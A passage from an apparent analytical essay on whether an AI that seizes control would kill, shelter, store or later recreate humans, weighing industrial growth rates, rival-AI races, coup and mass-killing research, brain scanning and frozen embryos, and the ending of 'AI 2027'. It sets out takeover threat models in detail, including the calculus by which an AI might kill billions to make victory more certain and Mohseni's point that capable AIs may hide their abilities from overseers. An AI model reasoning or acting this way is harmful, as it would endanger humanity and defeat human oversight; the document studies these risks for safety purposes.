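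The AI in this example saves only one person in eight hundred because it is willing to build shelters on the side but not to slow down for them, not because it wants a small population. It might even value every person equally. If it were willing to pause at all, it would have little reason to end the pause before there was room for everyone. With industry doubling monthly, the first month of the pause adds 10 million places and the last adds nearly three billion, but the AI loses about the same amount from each month of delay. If it values people equally and finds the first month worthwhile, it will find the later ones much more so. Even if it instead values each doubling of the number saved equally, every month brings the same benefit for the same loss, so it waits for everyone or for no one. It would end the pause partway only if saving a smaller number satisfied it, or if it had a fixed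 limit on how much it would sacrifice.

A doubling every month is very fast by human standards. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected examples of production surging under sudden demand. The fastest was American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, which grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, doubling about every five months. At that pace, 20 doublings would take nine years. An AI whose industry doubled yearly would finish the shelters just before the warming reached 12°C. If its industry accelerated but the shelter-building did not, it would have room for only about 40 million people when the warming reached that limit.

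But an AI that grew so fast would presumably get faster at building shelters too. By the time the warming reached 12°C, it would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Supplying eight billion people would take less than one per cent of that power, even if the shelters grew all their food under lamps. The most important assumption is therefore the starting figure of 10,000 places. If the AI began with eight million, it could house everyone in ten doublings, and its shelter capacity would only have to grow as fast as the rest of its industry.

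The oceans would also give people a little extra time, because water warms slowly and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives only the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. If industry doubled every month, heating the top hundred metres of the oceans by 12°C would take another four or five months, long enough to multiply the number of places by at least sixteen. But areas near the factories would overheat much sooner, and the AI might ruin farmland or cut off food supplies well before the whole planet became too hot.

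### Rivals in a hurry

If several AIs shared power, even patient ones might rush. Christiano explained that going a couple of days faster hardly increases what the AIs get in total but can give one of them a much larger share. He thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Suppose two AIs of equal size have industries that double every month, and they will later divide the universe in proportion to their industry. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share falls from a half to a third. With the same pause, a patient AI without rivals would lose only 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it would otherwise get, so the race makes the proportional loss about 20 billion times as large. If industry doubles yearly, the AI that pauses loses about three per cent of its share, which is still far more than slight care would justify.

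Feeding people, which would take four per cent of the AI's energy at first, would be much less of a handicap. With yearly doublings, it would set the AI back by about three weeks in total and leave it about four per cent smaller than its rival. That is too much for an AI that cares only slightly, but a moderately caring one might accept it. Keeping Earth cool enough to live on would be the bigger problem, because no AI could do that alone. If one AI stopped at the heat limit and the other carried on, everyone outside a shelter would die anyway.

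The AIs could avoid all this by agreeing to pause together. Each would then lose only the usual 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per month, and an AI that cared slightly could compensate one that did not care at all. Greenblatt therefore counts a race as a danger only if the AIs cannot coordinate. It is hard to say how likely that is. A rival could easily detect cheating on this scale, because factories that use hundreds of times the world's present energy would give off heat visible from space. But an AI might not trust its rival to keep the agreement once the rival had built up a lead in secret technology.

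Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about this too. One thought that several AIs could divide the universe between them and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another saw no reason why AIs would coordinate more easily than humans. A third put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80 per cent, but expected them to work together against humans, as colonial powers did while fighting each other. Soares did not expect long struggles over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, races between AIs are less of a threat to people, and human survival depends on what the winning AI wants.

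Competition might even protect people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that if humans can escape to a rival AI, each AI has a reason to treat them better. In his economic model, even an AI without rivals would not take everything, because it benefits from what humans produce. Both arguments are strongest in the first stage of the boom, when AIs still need human workers. They weaken once a robot costs less than a person's food. By the time Earth became too hot, AIs would not profit from attracting people, who would have nowhere to flee anyway.

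### Care that comes too late or never leads to action

Delay is especially harmful at the start of the shelter schedule. If industry and shelters both double every month, each month the AI delays starting the shelters halves the number of survivors. An AI that began five months late would have about 320,000 shelter places when it reached the heat limit, instead of 10 million. It would also have less time if it took over in the middle of a boom, as in *AI 2027*, where the AI already runs a large robot economy when it decides to kill people. If energy use had already grown 64-fold, only about four doublings would remain before the limit, and an AI starting with 10,000 places would end up with room for about 160,000 people.

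An AI might start protecting people late because it had not yet worked out what it valued, or because it had not yet thought of some reason to keep them, such as a possible trade with someone who wanted them alive. But a patient AI that knew its values might change would have good reason to be careful. If it saw a two per cent chance that it would later value humanity at a billionth of its resources, it should be willing to accept a month's delay. To stop everything for 20 months, it would need to put that chance at about one in three. An impatient AI would not wait for either reason, because it would lose far more from the delay.

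Greenblatt also worries that an AI might never act on a very small priority. People neglect many such tasks without much harm because they can return to them later. Keeping humans alive has a deadline, which could be only ten weeks away if industry doubled weekly. Even if the AI had a million small concerns, each worth a billionth of its resources, they would take up only a thousandth in total, and few would be as urgent. An AI that dealt with the most urgent ones first would get to saving humans early.

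An AI would also find it hard to overlook people who lived where it wanted to build. The men who wanted to save the bison in the 1880s could put it off for years because they had other work, far from the herds, but an AI that planned to replace a city with a factory would have to decide what to do with the inhabitants. Neglect seems more likely where the harm is indirect, such as when one part of the AI's industry overheats the planet while another part is responsible for shelters. The AI might also build the first 10,000 places as a trial, consider humanity's survival secured, and never get round to building the rest.

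## Whether killing people helps an AI take and keep power

An AI that had not yet secured its position would have a reason to kill people even if it needed none of their land or energy, because they might stop it. Christiano thought a weak AI might kill a great many people during a takeover. It might do so to carry out threats meant to make humans back down, or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. These deaths would come early, before the AI had so many resources that sparing people would take only a small share of them.

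### The danger of a second superintelligence

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second could rival the first even though humans alone might not. The first AI could try to watch everyone and shut down each attempt to build a rival, but people would try to evade it. Soares thinks killing them would be much easier, and asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists" behind it.

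The indifferent AI that Soares has in mind would kill people simply because that is easier than sparing them. If the AI cared a little, it would also matter how much easier killing was. Shulman's guards would use little energy and could also run people's homes and local machinery. They would be copies of the secure systems that the AI used everywhere else. Christiano also thought that humans would pose a negligible danger to even a moderately advanced AI civilisation.

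Shulman and Christiano are describing an AI that has already won. To build a rival under its rule, people would need chip factories, a large power supply and thousands of specialists, and would have to hide all of this from guards far cleverer than themselves. If the rival's industry started 20 doublings behind the AI's and grew at the same rate, it would stay a million times smaller. Soares's argument applies much better to the first weeks or months of a takeover, when other developers might be close to building their own superintelligence. Even then, the AI could remove most of the danger by seizing their datacentres, if it was strong enough.

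Humans could also damage an AI's industry without building a rival. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and an AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. In the model, humans have leverage over an AI that does not care about them if it depends on what they supply or if they can harm it when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures the harm as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so this fraction shrinks towards zero if the AI's production grows faster than humans' ability to do damage.

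A patient AI would have even less to fear from ordinary sabotage. If its industry doubled every month and humans somehow destroyed half of it, the AI would lose only a month of growth. Nothing humans could do to such an AI would matter much to it except defeating it permanently.

### Why slight care cannot pay for risk

Suppose winning is worth 1 to the AI and losing is worth 0, and that it adds a value w if most people survive, whoever wins. Let K be its chance of winning if it kills most people and L its chance if it lets them live. It then spares them only if

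K − L < w

Suppose the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning if it kills most people and a 99 per cent chance if it doesn't. Sparing them lowers its chance by 0.9 percentage points, so to spare them it would have to value their survival at almost one per cent of everything it could ever own. If it values their survival at only a billionth of that total, it would have to value it about nine million times more to spare them.

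| Extra chance of losing if the AI spares people | Care needed, as a multiple of a billionth | Delay that would lose a patient AI as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 50 million years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 5 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 5,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 5 years |

This is why an AI might kill billions of people to make its victory slightly more certain, even if a year later it would hold back its factories for a month to save everyone. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks an AI that counted human survival among its main aims might still choose not to kill them.

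Killing people might instead lower the AI's chance of winning, because it might provoke a stronger response. If it lowered that chance by even one in a million, the AI would avoid it even if it didn't care about people at all. Slight care changes the decision only when the AI's chances of winning with and without killing people differ by less than a billionth. An AI still fighting for control could hardly estimate them that precisely, so its decision would depend almost entirely on whether it thought killing people would help it win.

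### Weak AIs and overwhelming ones

A commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought killing people would usually help. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, killing them would make the rest of its plan far simpler and less dependent on luck. The commenter could imagine people surviving only if a single AI became so powerful so quickly that people couldn't threaten it. The commenter also pointed out that Greenblatt and others who expect survivors tend to find such sudden jumps implausible.

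Gradual AI progress is a real difficulty for the view that killing people would do little to help an AI take power. The first systems able to attempt a takeover may be only just strong enough, and an AI in that position would be the most dangerous to everyone else. Greenblatt replied that an AI can also gain power gradually. At each stage, killing large numbers of people would make the outcome less predictable and might provoke a harsher response, so the AI would do better to keep quietly gaining control. By the end it might be so secure, as he thinks the AI in *AI 2027* is, that killing people would make almost no difference to its prospects.

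Much therefore depends on how long an AI could safely wait. A patient AI would lose only about two parts in a billion by waiting ten years. If it felt safe, it would wait until it was overwhelmingly strong to avoid the risk of losing, and by then it could leave people alive at little risk to itself. But it might not feel safe. Developers often replace their models within a year, and a competitor might build something stronger. An AI in that position might prefer a poor chance now to none later, and it would then be fighting when killing people was most useful to it.

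Humans would have a similar reason to act early. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard bargaining theory of war to AIs with broadly human abilities, and argues that two common causes of war would be unusually strong. Each side would struggle to judge the other's strength, partly because people cannot easily measure an AI's abilities or see how it works. Neither side could count on the other to keep a bargain, because the balance of power could shift suddenly.

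Mohseni models the second problem over two periods. Humans can halt the AI's progress after the first period, and do so whenever they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Both sides might gain if the AI could commit to good terms, but it would later be strong enough to break its promise. Mohseni also shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, all capable AIs, including well-meaning ones, may hide their abilities, so people might not discover an AI's strength until the AI used it.

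Mohseni recommends that humans preserve their ability to harm an AI, since it may be their last leverage. In the model, this ability can only improve the terms humans get, but in a real conflict the AI could also strike first to remove it. A cautious AI might therefore make a deal with humans who can harm it, while a desperate one might kill them.

### What coups and wars suggest

Greenblatt argued in the discussion of his notes that human coups are "surprisingly bloodless", and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. He thought this would carry over to AI. The evidence largely supports him about coups. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, found that just under half of 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 killed anyone. Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, gives death tolls for seven coups and failed attempts in Benin. Five killed nobody, and the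 other two killed nine people in total. But Marshall also lists 200 deaths in a failed Angolan coup in 1977.

These figures cover the coup and its direct results, including reported executions of ousted leaders and plotters, according to Marshall and Marshall (2016) in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*. They can miss most of the killing that follows. In Indonesia in 1965, plotters killed six generals in a failed coup, and the army and its allies then killed half a million people or more. In *Repression after Coups*, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov found that repression rose most after the overthrow of left-wing governments, which often had the support of organisations that could mobilise large crowds. *The programmatic coup* reports more torture and political killing after successful coups by officers with an ideological programme. New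 rulers seem to become more violent when they fear the population or want to remake society, and an AI might do both.

De Bruin's results also suggest when an AI could win without much violence. Coups against military regimes were less bloody than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin attributes this partly to military rulers being better at judging whether a coup will succeed. Military rulers also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. Similarly, people facing an AI might surrender if they could see that they had lost and expected to live. If Goldstein is right, they would find it hard to tell that they had lost or to believe that the AI would let them live.

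Several commenters objected that a coup leader who killed the public would have nobody left to tax or command, whereas an AI with enough robots would not need people. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens, and that indiscriminate killing would not help them take power, though he accepted that it might help an AI. Another commenter answered that even these rulers have to sell their minerals abroad, and that foreign governments often punish regimes for killing a few thousand people.

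Research on mass killing supports the objection more than Greenblatt's reply does. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) built a model in which mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is not very productive. Their data on countries and ethnic groups confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. An AI with a robot workforce would be an extreme case, since it would want the resources and have almost no use for human labour. Most rulers of oil states have never tried to exterminate their subjects, but they still need soldiers and workers.

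Wars of conquest may be a closer comparison, since a conqueror often wants the land without the people. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons for attacks on civilians. Some governments were desperate to win a long and bloody war, or at least to lose fewer of their own soldiers. Others wanted to annex territory and saw its inhabitants as a military threat and a source of future rebellion. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes adds that democracies have been especially likely to attack civilians when desperate, so decent values at home did not guarantee restraint.

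Weakness had a similar effect in occupied Italy between 1943 and 1945. Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri argue in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization* that an occupier became more dangerous to civilians when the front line was moving, because its information was poor and its supplies were insecure. A newly dominant AI might have much the same problems for a while. A secure one would have neither, but it would still want the land and would have to decide whether to move the people living there or kill them.

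### Whether killing ninety per cent helps more than thirty

Greenblatt asked whether an AI would improve its odds by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. The answer depends on how the danger from humans changes as their numbers fall. Suppose all eight billion people together have a one per cent chance of defeating the AI, and this chance is proportional to the number left alive. Killing 30 per cent reduces it to 0.7 per cent, and killing 90 per cent reduces it to 0.1 per cent. If the AI valued everyone equally, and humanity as a whole a billionth as much as holding power, it would have to value people about ten million times more to spare the extra 4.8 billion.

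But the danger people pose to the AI is probably not proportional to their number. Resistance depends on working governments, armies, power grids and chip factories, which would probably have collapsed long before 90 per cent of people were dead. Killing more people after that would help the AI far less and would still take effort. Slight care alone could stop the killing only very late, because it would not justify sparing a million people if they added more than about one in eight trillion to the AI's risk of defeat. The AI would have a more ordinary reason to stop if it had other uses for its machines.

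Human allies might give an AI a practical reason to kill fewer people, as Greenblatt notes. Besides the workers it would need at first, it might want people to fight or govern for it. Many of these people would presumably turn against it if it killed their families, so its need for their help could protect a large part of the population for a while.

The protection would cover some people more than others. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same help from any of several groups, competition between them drives each group's reward down to what it would get with no deal. The AI would have to treat people well only if it could not replace them. It might protect one cooperative country or the staff of certain factories while attacking everyone else. Once robots could do their work, it would lose this reason to protect even them.

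### Deaths from attempts that fail

Some of the killing might be done by AIs that fail to take power. Human plotters often act on poor odds. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts worldwide. Failure can also lead to war. *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup.

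Greenblatt thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, because at least one may benefit from killing on a large scale. If 20 rogue AIs each had an independent five per cent chance of benefiting, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. The commenter who thought killing would simplify an AI's plans did not see why the number of AIs mattered, since they thought nearly any AI without overwhelming power would benefit from killing. If the commenter is right, a single weak AI is dangerous enough, and Greenblatt's point adds little.

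A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well be unable to. By the time a much stronger AI took over, people might have survived one attack and perhaps become much harder to surprise, but there might also be far fewer of them. The stronger AI could care strongly about every person alive and still find only a small population left. Greenblatt points out that precautions against such attacks could save many lives even if they failed to prevent a takeover.

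### Who would be left

A conflict that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 80 million alive. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a horrible war between AIs and humans was reasonably likely. The commenter at first doubted that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people, but later decided that it plausibly could. The survivors would probably be scattered, with no industry and little ability to threaten anyone. The AI might leave them alone because finding them all would not be worth the effort.

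People who survived the war would still not be safe, because the same AI might go on to overheat the planet. If it valued all of humanity at a billionth, and each person equally, saving any group of fewer than about 140 million would be worth less to it than avoiding a month's delay. The more people died in the war, the less the AI would be willing to slow down for the rest. It could still save some of them by building shelters without pausing, perhaps 10 million, as in the earlier example where shelters and industry grow at the same pace.

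An AI might also keep a group it already controlled, such as its former workers or the population of a region that had surrendered. Once it was secure, guarding them would be easy and their survival would no longer endanger it. Even an AI that had killed billions of people to take power might then look after the survivors generously.

Such people would be survivors of a war or the remains of a workforce, and nobody would have selected them to preserve the species. Eighty million people would be more than enough to avoid inbreeding, but a few hundred in an isolated valley might not be, unless the AI brought them together with others. The number of survivors would depend on how the fighting went, and it might not stay small. If 10,000 survivors doubled every 35 years, roughly the world's pace in the 1960s, there would be eight billion people again after about 700 years. An AI that wanted only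 to preserve the species would have no particular reason to let the population grow that large.

The two cases could overlap if an AI with species-level care expected to kill nearly everyone. It might hide a few thousand people beforehand, provided they added less than a billionth to its risk of losing. But gathering them in advance could expose its plans, so it would usually do better to win first and then collect whoever was left. The war would then have killed most people and the AI's slight care would have saved some of the rest, leaving a remnant much like the one in the prediction.

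## Storing people and restarting humanity later

An AI that did not want to slow down for people could put off deciding how many to keep. It could store them, or store whatever it would need to make new ones, and then build its factories. Eight billion deaths might be reversible if it stored enough of each person to revive them, but if it stored only what it needed to make new people, it could restart humanity without bringing back anyone who had lived before.

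### Four things an AI might store

It would be best to store living people who could later be woken, but nobody can do this for long. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the blood flow, but only for an hour or so. Nectome, a brain preservation company, fixes a brain's structure in place with aldehydes, which embalmers also use. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay whose author Nectome paid, points out that people preserved this way could stay in arctic permafrost indefinitely, even if the power failed and the company closed. But nobody knows how to revive them, and the procedure would kill a living person. For now, the method is better thought of as a way to keep a brain until someone can scan it.

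A brain scan would record one particular mind. Embryos and genetic records would preserve the species but none of its present members. Books, films and letters would not preserve those people either, even if an AI used them to imitate the dead. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up a memory. A faithful copy of the brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

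| What the AI stores | What it could bring back | Who has died for good | What a restart would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people in suspension | The same people | Nobody, if revival works | A way to revive them and somewhere to live |
| Brain scans | The same minds, if a copy counts as the same person | Nobody, or everyone if a copy does not count | Computers to run the minds, or new bodies |
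| Frozen embryos | New people, descended from the old | Everyone alive at the time | Wombs, carers and a language |
| Genetic and cultural records | New people and some of the old culture | Everyone alive at the time | Wombs, carers, a language, and a way to make an embryo from a DNA sequence |

Language might be the easiest part of a restart, because an AI trained on human writing could speak to the children in any widely written language. Languages that few people ever wrote down would disappear. Much ordinary experience would disappear too. According to the essay on preservation, no number of books can fully convey what it was like to grow up without electricity. With no adults to compare themselves with, the first children would learn what humans are like from the AI, which could leave out whatever it liked.

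### Frozen embryos and artificial wombs

Thaddeus Pierce was born in Ohio on 26 July 2025 from an embryo that a clinic had frozen in 1994. The embryo had spent 11,148 days in storage, about thirty and a half years, which his parents' doctor believes is a record, according to *Ohio couple welcomes baby boy from 30-year-old frozen embryo* (2025). Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* puts the time at 31 years and 56 days or more, perhaps because it also counts the pregnancy. This is only the longest storage anyone has tried, and nobody could have tried much longer because doctors first froze human embryos in the early 1980s.

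*Couple Welcomes Baby From 1994 Embryo in Rare 'Embryo Adoption'* reports that the Pierces received three embryos. One did not survive thawing, and doctors implanted the other two, one of which led to a birth. Three embryos are too few to establish a success rate, but if a third of all stored embryos led to births, an AI would need 120,000 to produce the 40,000 people Smith recommended for a starship. American clinics alone probably hold several times that many, so enough embryos for a restart already exist. However, they come mostly from people who could get fertility treatment and would represent humanity rather badly.

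Replacing the womb is a bigger problem. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept eight fetal lambs alive in fluid-filled bags, and they later asked for permission to try the system on extremely premature babies (Scientific American, *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon*). Vitara Biomedical, which licensed the technology, has supported lambs for 10 to 28 days without harm, according to Femtech Insider's *Vitara Raises $50M to Advance Womb-Like Technology for Premature Babies* (2024). The company has raised more than $125 million, which Medical Brief takes as a sign that human trials may be near, but the field is secretive.

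An Australian group is testing an artificial placenta in sheep. The fetus's heart powers it, without an outside pump. The group's leader, Matt Kemp, hopes to give premature babies another three or four weeks of growth and thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026)).

Both devices take over from a mother late in pregnancy. Neither could grow a baby from an embryo, which takes about 38 weeks and requires the embryo to implant and grow a placenta. An AI clever enough to take over the world might solve this in a few years, and it would have no deadline because the embryos could stay in storage. With today's technology, though, restarting humanity from embryos would require living women.

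### How far brain mapping is from a human mind

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google had made with the Janelia research campus and other partners (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). The map includes all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The work took ten years and traced 125 million connections, according to the Russian news story *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

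A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as a fly's. At the fly project's pace, mapping one would take about five million years. Researchers are getting faster, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of America's yearly income. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled, so they need more checking by hand.

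The method destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and software traces each neuron from one image to the next.

The finished map shows which neurons connect but very little about how they behave. For that, researchers need recordings from a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously recorded every individual signal from even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons. Researchers also don't know which details a faithful copy must include. Hormones, the brain's supporting cells and particular proteins might all matter. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* notes that the maps are progressing from flies towards mice, while it becomes clearer that understanding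 a brain takes much more than mapping it.

A superintelligent AI might still find scanning easy, but it would have to develop the technique itself, whereas it could freeze embryos using methods humans already have. If it took power before it could scan people, it would have to preserve their brains without being sure that the chemicals would keep everything that mattered.

### The ending of *AI 2027*

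The AI in *AI 2027* can scan brains by mid-2030 but does so only after releasing its biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors, including sailors on submarines and people who had prepared bunkers. The AI could have kept a remnant population by leaving these survivors alone, so it clearly does not want one. The story calls the scans and genomes in the AI's memory bank the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

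If the AI cares about the quality of the scans, it is odd that it kills people before scanning them. Brains begin to decay within hours at room temperature. If a robot needed an hour for each body, the AI would need about 330 million robots to reach everyone within a day. In the story, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output doubled every six months after that, there would be about 70 million by mid-2030, and the scanning would take nearly five days. An AI that wanted to revive people would do better to scan them first, or at least to spread the killing over a longer period. Scanning them afterwards makes more sense for an AI that wants a record and doesn't mind some damage.

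The creatures in the imitation offices are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", and their approval satisfies some of the drives the AI acquired in training. An AI that can engineer these creatures could presumably also restart humanity, since it has the genomes, the scans and any wombs it needs, but it does not want to.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes wondered whether an AI could satisfy a desire for living humans with a fake that takes fewer resources, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet, and thought many human desires do work this way. But many people who own plush toys still get a dog, so a substitute may leave part of the desire unsatisfied. The creatures in *AI 2027* are a perfect substitute only because the AI wants approval and doesn't much care who gives it.

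### Whether storage is quicker than shelter

Storing people has advantages for an AI in a hurry. Stored people need no food or air, cannot build a rival, and take up very little room. Raw microscope images of a brain take far more data than a record of the wiring they reveal, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of even a small mammal's brain would take around an exabyte, or a million terabytes. If a human brain needed 3,000 times as much, the images for eight billion people would still fit into about 4,000 tonnes of the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

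Some people therefore suggest that the AI's best option is to digitise everyone at the start, expand its industry across Earth at full speed, and run the minds or rebuild their bodies when convenient. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes added that this would keep the AI's options open, because it could later reconstruct the Solar System and put people back in it. That would disappoint only potential buyers of humans who insisted on the original. The same commenter was surprised that Greenblatt thought physical survival would take only about a thousand times as many resources as uploads, since looking after living people for generations seemed to them far more demanding than leaving people "on ice".

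Greenblatt replied that the initial delay would matter far more than upkeep. The AI would have to round people up whether it sheltered them or scanned them before they died, and he thought the two delays "seem comparable". Keeping people alive would therefore take few more resources than storing scans of them.

The commenter then questioned where the AI would build, since sparing Earth might mean starting its solar collectors from the Moon and then Mercury, which seemed much slower than using Earth. Greenblatt suggested that the AI could expand on Earth until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, then resume expanding and improve the shelters later. The commenter came to agree that the initial slowdown was the main question, but still thought the AI would lose a lot by it.

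Greenblatt is right about the rounding up, but a scanner can be reused for the next person, unlike a shelter place, which one person occupies permanently. In the earlier schedule, an AI starts with room for 10,000 people, doubles this every month, and has room for everyone after about 20 months. If it instead started with 10,000 scanners, doubled their number every month, and each scanner took a day per brain, it would finish scanning everyone in about 14 months.

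Storing people instead of sheltering them saves between five and six months, and a delay that long would lose a patient AI about a ten-billionth of what it could ever reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth for humanity would have little reason to care about the difference, especially as most people would much rather live in a shelter. An AI willing to give up only a hundredth of a billionth might store people but not shelter them. The time saved also depends on how quickly the scanners work. If each brain took a month to scan, the AI would need about 19 months, and storage would save almost nothing. If the AI only had to preserve each brain with chemicals and could scan it centuries later, it might finish in less than 14 months.

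Greenblatt's reply does not work for embryos and genomes, because the AI would not have to round anyone up. The embryos are already in tanks of liquid nitrogen at a few thousand clinics, and a small fleet of robots could collect enough of them while the factories kept growing. Research databases hold the genomes of more than a million people, which the AI could copy in hours. It would lose essentially nothing by collecting the embryos and copying the genomes, even if it were impatient or racing a rival.

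In the model of the AI's choice, storing embryos reduces the fixed cost F almost to zero. An AI that valued humanity's survival at a trillionth of its resources would not accept a month's delay to keep Earth habitable, but it would store some embryos. Mass death followed by a restart is therefore most likely if the AI cares extremely weakly, and about the species. Storing embryos would achieve nothing for an AI that cared about existing people.

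But the same AI could keep a few thousand living people almost as easily. It could collect them from a single town and house them without pausing its industry, and they could carry the embryos, raise the children and teach them to speak. A hundred women could each bear several children from unrelated embryos, which would give the group far more genetic variety than a group that size would normally have. An AI could therefore use embryos to keep a smaller group of living people, or to replace the group entirely. It would have reason to do without living people only if it already had artificial wombs, or if it found even a small group troublesome.

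### Whether stored people are dead

If an AI scanned everyone and let their bodies die, the death toll would be anywhere from zero to eight billion, depending on which scanned people count as dead. The easiest case to judge is a scan that never runs. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI could keep uploads paused until it had a reason to start them, such as meeting an alien AI that valued biological minds. The commenter thought such a reason so unlikely to arise that the people would be as good as dead. Greenblatt agreed that an upload that never runs again is dead, but he expected the AI to run at least some uploads, because this would take so few resources that any motive would be enough.

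That seems right if the AI made the scans because it wanted humans to go on living. Running all eight billion minds at the 20 watts a brain uses would take 160 gigawatts, less than one per cent of the world's present energy use. But an AI that kept the scans as historical records would have no reason to run them. An AI might also run a representative few and leave the rest paused, no better off than the dead unless it later decided to run them. This would recreate the remnant population inside a computer.

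Storing people without their consent is a harder problem. Greenblatt said that counting every upload made without consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates. The commenter who favoured storage doubted that most people would prefer to keep their bodies once they understood the choice, and argued that an AI might reasonably conclude it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt answered that it would be quite a natural rule for an AI not to upload people who regard it as death unless there is no better option. He expected an AI to keep humans alive mostly because it wanted to give them what they want, and he thought shelters would take only slightly more resources than storage.

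The commenter also worried about consent under pressure. Suppose an AI offers people a choice between death, a modest life in a shelter, and life as an upload at a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might eventually choose to be uploaded, but the AI would have created the situation that made the choice attractive. The commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best" and suggested an online survey asking whether ordinary people would count being uploaded this way as death. Another commenter thought that many people, particularly those who are religious and expect their souls to live on, would be more frightened of uploading than of dying.

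Under Greenblatt's definition of death, a person's objection counts even if they only hate what happens to them after the upload, so whether a scan made today killed someone could depend on how the AI treats the copy a thousand years later. That makes counting deaths awkward, but people would care how their copies are treated. A stored mind cannot run away or die, and whoever holds it can run it under any conditions. Nectome will let customers name circumstances in which it should cremate them, such as when a malicious AI might get their remains.

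Even willing volunteers may disagree about whether the copy would be them. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside questions about consciousness and whether personality would be preserved, which no brain map could answer. Someone who believes that a perfect copy is a different person would consider a destructive scan death, even if the copy were grateful for it.

### Making new people or keeping old ones

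A rough calculation suggests that an AI that kept embryos or genomes, and later enclosed the Sun, could make new people with a tiny fraction of the resources it would lose by delaying its expansion to preserve the people now alive. If a child needs 10,000 watts of light to grow its food, raising eight billion children to the age of 20 would take about a ten-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. Delaying expansion by a month would lose the AI more than ten billion stars. Nobody seems to have put numbers on the opposing argument, that an AI should preserve people because recreating them later would take more resources.

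The argument is much stronger when it concerns what particular people know. An AI could not recreate a dead person's memories from a genome. The essay on preservation compares saving those memories to a rich person keeping a great-grandmother's notes instead of burning them for fuel. The information in each brain is unique, it takes little room, and someone may eventually want it. This is a reason to scan everyone, but not necessarily to keep anyone alive.

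Critics who think a small viable population would be enough point out that nobody would keep a billion sloths to conserve the species, and that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would use fewer resources and be easier to control. If the AI only wanted examples of human biology or behaviour, it could learn nearly everything from a well-chosen sample, much as pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a thousand of its residents.

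Unlike frozen embryos, a small living population also preserves abilities that the AI might not know how to reproduce. Children learn a great deal from adults that nobody has written down, so an AI unsure which parts mattered would be safer keeping some adults alive. But a small population would lose whatever only a few people know, such as a language with a dozen speakers. An AI unsure what it would later want could keep a few thousand people and scan the rest, if it was willing to take the time. Otherwise, it could still save the few thousand people and the embryo tanks before its factories made the surface unlivable.

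## Whether outside buyers would pay for everyone or for a sample

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep some if someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks such payment is somewhat more likely than kindness to protect people. How many people it protected would depend on what the buyers wanted, which might be anything from eight billion free people to one good set of records.

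### Three ways an AI could be paid

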